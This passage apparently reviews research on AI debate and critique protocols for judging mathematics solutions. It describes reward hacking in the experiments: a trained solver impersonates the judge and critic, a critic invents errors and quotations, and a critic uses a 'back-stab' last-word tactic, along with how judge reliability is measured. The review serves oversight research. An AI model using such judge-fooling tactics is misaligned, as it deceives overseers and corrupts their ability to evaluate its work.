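For the three pairs that gained from debate, the full exchange used about twice as many tokens as a single critique and cost between two and four times as much. Judging 1,000 answers with the larger Qwen pair would cost about $21 with one critique and $59 with full debates. The savings could pay for another independent critique of each answer, and Arcadia Alignment's results on averaging suggest this may be a better use of the money. A developer could also run the full exchange only when the critic disagrees, which would be for about 23% of answers with the larger Qwen pair.

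More text from the proposer's side is not a good substitute for a critic. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate answer, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one did 5.6 points worse.

If a person has to act on the critique, their time may cost more than the tokens. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI runs on every proposed change to its own code. They let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

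Suppose a correct comment saves an engineer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. A rebuttal costing a few cents could pay for itself by removing one false alarm in a hundred, as long as it did not also stop the system from reporting real bugs.

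## Rebuttal as part of training

Rebuttal can matter when debaters train on verdicts, even if it changes few verdicts on finished debates. Elasky and colleagues found that later speeches left most verdicts unchanged, but they did not train the models or study how rebuttal affects training. In training, each verdict is also a reward, so the kinds of argument that win become more common in later debates. A rebuttal that defeats a rare trick can therefore keep it from becoming common.

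Suppose a critic attacks correct solutions and, in 2% of debates, bluffs by inventing an error. A bluff convinces the judge 80% of the time if the solver doesn't reply and 20% of the time if it does. The critic's ordinary objections succeed 30% of the time either way. Deleting the rebuttals from these debates would change only about 1.2% of verdicts. But a critic trained without rebuttals would learn to bluff almost every time, because bluffs would succeed far more often than ordinary objections, and the judge would end up rejecting about 80% of correct solutions. A critic trained with rebuttals would stop bluffing, because bluffs would succeed less often than ordinary objections. Deleting the rebuttals after that training would again change hardly any verdicts, because there would be no bluffs left to answer. Rebuttals deter bluffing here by making it less rewarding during training, so the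 critic doesn't need to foresee the reply.

The solver is rewarded for a persuasive rebuttal whether or not its solution is right, so rebuttals create another opportunity for reward hacking, in which a model learns to please a flawed judge instead of doing the task well. When Kenton and colleagues deploy the trained model, they use only its first speech, without the critique or any reply. In that case, a rebuttal is worth having in training if it leads to better first speeches, even if the rebuttal itself is misleading.

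### Training debaters with assigned answers

The first of these training experiments had no rebuttals. For Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for assigned answers to hidden-text questions from QuALITY. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models did not engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan gave each debater only one speech. Neither debater saw the other's argument, though each could try to anticipate it.

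The debaters' reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred their answer. Later versions beat earlier ones, so training made them more persuasive. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Both figures are averages over the same range of weaker and stronger debaters, so the gain came from training the judge. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

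Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) added a reply in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Each debate had two rounds, with both debaters speaking simultaneously in each, and the two second-round speeches could answer the two opening ones. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged.

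The training method compared two versions of each speech. For an opening, the researchers continued the debate from each version with two possible second speeches and averaged the judge's final confidence. They then trained the model to prefer the version that scored better. An opening could therefore earn reward for how well it held up after the other side replied.

Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during this training, and the debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story. By contrast, models trained as consultants quoted less, and judges became no more accurate. In the fully trained consultant's second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotations from its first speeches.

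However, the replies do not seem to have caused the improvement. Arnesen and colleagues trained another model for debates with one speech per side, and judges were just as accurate in those debates. They also tested double consultancy, in which neither side sees the other's case. Averaged over all stages of training, accuracy was 77% with two-round debate and 75% with double consultancy, so the replies seem to have made little difference.

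The one-speech experiment isolates the effect of training even better. A one-speech debate and a one-speech double consultancy look identical to the judge because neither includes replies, so they differ only in whether the models trained against an opponent. At the start, judges were equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every version of the debate model than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant against all but the last consultant. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim is rewarded less when the judge can compare it with a better-supported one. Competition between opening speeches can therefore discourage unsupported claims even without a rebuttal.

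The debaters may have been too weak to give useful replies. In one published debate, about why a family is travelling through space, both debaters use their second speech to accuse the other of misinterpreting a character's words. The judge cannot see the story, so the same accusation from both sides does little to show which reading is right.

### Training a solver against a critic

When researchers assign the answers, training can improve the arguments but not the answers. Kenton and colleagues removed that restriction in August 2026. Their solver, Alice, chooses her own answer to a mathematics problem, and their critic, Bob, attacks it. The judge reads Alice's solution alone (A), with Bob's critique (AB), or with the critique and Alice's rebuttal (ABA).

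Alice and Bob are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, given different instructions and trained in both roles. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stays fixed. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and each has a known final answer. The researchers used these answers to measure progress, but not to calculate rewards in any of the three protocols. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

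The judge gives eight independent verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six favour her, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In ABA, where Alice replies to Bob's critique, her rebuttal earns the same reward as her solution. For each training example, the researchers choose one speech at random, generate several versions of it from the same starting point, and complete the debate from each one. A solution's reward in ABA therefore depends on the judge's verdicts after both the critique and the reply.

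Using a model's verdicts as rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Its weakness is that reward can rise while the work gets worse. Kenton and colleagues detect this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*)),

where *a* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *b* the number of wrong answers it accepts, *c* the number of correct answers it rejects and *d* the number of wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

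For example, suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after she learns to fool the judge.

| | Correct accepted | Correct rejected | Wrong accepted | Wrong rejected | Alice's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| After | 68 | 2 | 27 | 3 | 0.95 | 71% | 0.15 |

Her reward has risen by 0.23, though her mathematics has not improved. The judge is still 71% accurate because most of the answers are correct, but its MCC shows that it can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

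Something similar happened under protocol A. Alice's reward kept rising, while the judge's MCC fell and her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and these appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

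With a critic, the MCC was stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Late in training she still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but she did not impersonate anyone.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (A) | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and critique (AB) | 4 | 74.7% |
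| Known correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic's 2.1-point advantage recovers about 45% of the gap between A and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that AB has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy lasted. On tasks without known answers, a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks, and so cannot stop training then.

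Slower training may explain some of that persistence. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, to a quarter of the usual value. They also used only half of each batch for Alice's solutions. Both changes would delay hacking, though they would not obviously raise the peak. Running A with the same learning rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

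Two other results suggest that the critic's response mattered. Kenton and colleagues tried showing the judge two independent solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, which resembles a single-turn debate except that both solutions could give the same answer. With this setup, Alice learned to hack the judge faster than under A. The researchers also tried critics that did not train alongside Alice, and these did no better than having no critic.

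The second result seems to conflict with the study by Arcadia Alignment, where choosing stronger critiques gave almost no improvement over an ordinary critique. But that study selected from solutions an untrained model had already written, so its solver could not learn, over many steps, how to get past a fixed critic.

### When a rebuttal helped

With the standard judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage for ABA over AB in preliminary experiments. The critique alone kept the judge reliable, so there were few errors left for the reply to correct.

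They then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The weakened judge stayed most reliable under ABA, less so under AB and least under A, and Alice's accuracy on held-out problems followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge under AB.

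The rebuttal did not stop the judge's decline. The weakened judge's MCC started lower under ABA than the standard judge's did under AB, and it fell about as quickly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for keeping accuracy high than the starting level.

The debates themselves were less encouraging. Under AB, the weakened judge was easily swayed, and Bob relied mostly on what the researchers call "audacious bluffs". He invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed she had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. When his objections were valid, they mostly concerned copying mistakes.

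Under ABA, Bob kept bluffing, and Alice answered with bold type, capitals and accusations of her own. But her solutions improved, and the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Unlike in the example at the start of this section, the reply did not eliminate bluffing, but it may have made it less effective.

A reply could help such a judge by supplying reasoning that the judge cannot do alone. If Bob falsely says that 17 × 24 is 418, Alice can write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. A judge that cannot reason at length may still be able to check those short steps. Alternatively, forceful language from both sides might cancel out, leaving the judge with only the mathematics. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

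The size of the rebuttal's benefit is also uncertain. The researchers list repeated runs for A and AB with the standard judge but none for ABA, so some of the difference could be chance. In addition, ABA trains three speeches with equal probability, so only a third of its examples train the solution, compared with half in AB. As with the critic's effect, this slower training may have delayed some of the hacking.

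### Word limits and the balance between the sides

These results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early experiments without a limit, Kenton and colleagues found that his critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured length, and Bob could tailor his attack to a solution that Alice had already finished. When Bob wins every time, Alice gets no reward for either correct or incorrect solutions, so her training no longer favours correct ones.

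The researchers therefore tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. They did not limit the solution or the private reasoning before each speech. Alice's accuracy changed in a similar way under all three limits. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

A short limit also restricts useful criticism. Bob can reason for as long as he likes about a subtle error but may be unable to explain it in 150 words. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

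Telling Bob to be honest didn't change the behaviour he learned. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered, and another told him to make the strongest case against Alice, but training produced the same behaviour with both. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because he got more reward when the judge rejected the solution. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

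The researchers then kept the solver fixed and used the known answers to reward Bob for being right. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. An effective reply therefore takes more than knowing where the error is. The judge may change its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may be too noisy for Bob to learn which explanations work.

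Kenton and colleagues paired versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training in AB with a 100-word limit. Both improved early on, and their win rates became somewhat stable after about 40% of training. There was no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies.

### When the critic speaks last

A rebuttal does less to protect a correct solution if the critic can answer it. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) tested a two-speech and a four-speech protocol in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. In the two-speech protocol, a proposer solves a mathematics problem and a critic responds. The four-speech protocol adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final speech from the critic.

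Both debaters were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct. They trained on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, with either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of Qwen as the judge. With the Llama judge, both protocols improved the proposer's accuracy more than consultancy did, though less than training on correct answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods gave similar results, because that judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began and a critic could add little.

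In the four-speech debates, the critic learned to exploit both judges. It attacked solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were correct. It also learned what Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab" strategy, in which its first speech said that the solution appeared correct and its final speech declared it wrong. The proposer therefore had no criticism to answer in its rebuttal and no chance to speak after the attack.

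The Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 of about 100 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The change was slower and less extreme with the Qwen judge. Rejecting correct solutions is the opposite of the error in Kenton and colleagues' protocol A, where the judge accepted too many wrong ones.

The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. The training method ran eight debates on each question and compared each reward with the group's average. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of those and 5% of the wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.125. Correct solutions average 0.075 above this and wrong ones 0.075 below, so training still favours correct solutions even though the judge rejects 80% of them. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, that difference would disappear,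 as it did when Bob had no word limit.

Kenton and colleagues also found that the solver could do well even when the judge became less reliable. They instructed both players to mislead the weakened judge. Alice, the solver, soon stopped following that instruction because correct solutions won more often. Bob invented arithmetic errors throughout training, which made the judge less reliable, but Alice still reached about the same peak accuracy as she did without the instructions.

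The four-speech result therefore shows a risk in who gets the last word, not that rebuttals are useless. Alice can answer everything Bob says in ABA, but in the four-speech protocol the critic, who has Bob's role, can hold back an accusation until nobody can reply. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements simultaneously, or penalising the critic when the proposer identifies a false criticism. Simultaneous statements would still go unanswered, but neither side could tailor its statement to the other's.

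Studies without training could easily miss such tactics. Arcadia Alignment selected from an untrained critic's speeches, a method that can reveal only behaviour the critic already shows reasonably often. Training can make a very rare tactic common by rewarding it over many steps.

The evidence from Wells and colleagues is preliminary. They report one random seed per condition and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They also limited each private reasoning step and each speech to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think this limit artificially weakened a model that could otherwise solve most of the problems, and point out that their own study used a harder set of problems and more capable models.

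### Whether weak judges benefit from more speeches

Kenton and colleagues' result for ABA appears to contradict Khan and colleagues' 2024 finding that weak model judges do worse in longer debates. In the 2024 test, GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as a judge after the second round. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the value of a reply.

| | Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 |
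|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions about a story the judge cannot read | Mathematics problems the judge can read in full |
| Answers | Assigned, one correct and one wrong | Chosen by the solver |
| Debaters | Untrained GPT-4-Turbo, with the best of 16 drafts | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, trained on the judge's verdicts |
| Why the judge was weak | Older, less capable model | Newer model with its reasoning switched off and its response cut short |
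| Length | Up to six rounds, or twelve speeches | Three speeches |
| What the researchers measured | Accuracy of verdicts at each length | Reliability of the judge and accuracy of solutions during training |
| Result for the weak judge | Less accurate after two rounds | More reliable with a rebuttal, and better solutions |

The difference in debate length alone resolves much of the contradiction. After two rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo had read four speeches, one more than an ABA debate contains. Its decline came over speeches five to twelve, and Kenton and colleagues did not test debates that long. A weak judge could benefit from one reply and still get confused by several more.

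The judges also needed different kinds of help. Khan and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5-Turbo deliberated poorly in longer debates, and that later speeches often added no new quotations. The weakened Gemini judge already had the whole problem but couldn't work through it, so a reply that sets out a short calculation can help. But a judge with this weakness doesn't necessarily benefit from a reply. The Llama judge also saw the whole problem, and it became less reliable when the critic had the last word.

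Khan and colleagues measured how the number of speeches affects a judge with the same debaters. Kenton and colleagues compared models trained under different rules, so their judges were assessing different solutions. ABA could lead to better solutions even if the rebuttal did little to improve the verdict on any particular one.

Researchers could separate these effects by training one solver with AB and another with ABA, then showing the same weakened judge each solver's debates with and without a rebuttal. If the ABA solver wrote better solutions but removing its rebuttals barely changed the verdicts, the benefit would have come from training. If removing rebuttals made the judge much less accurate with both solvers, the judge would need the rebuttal.
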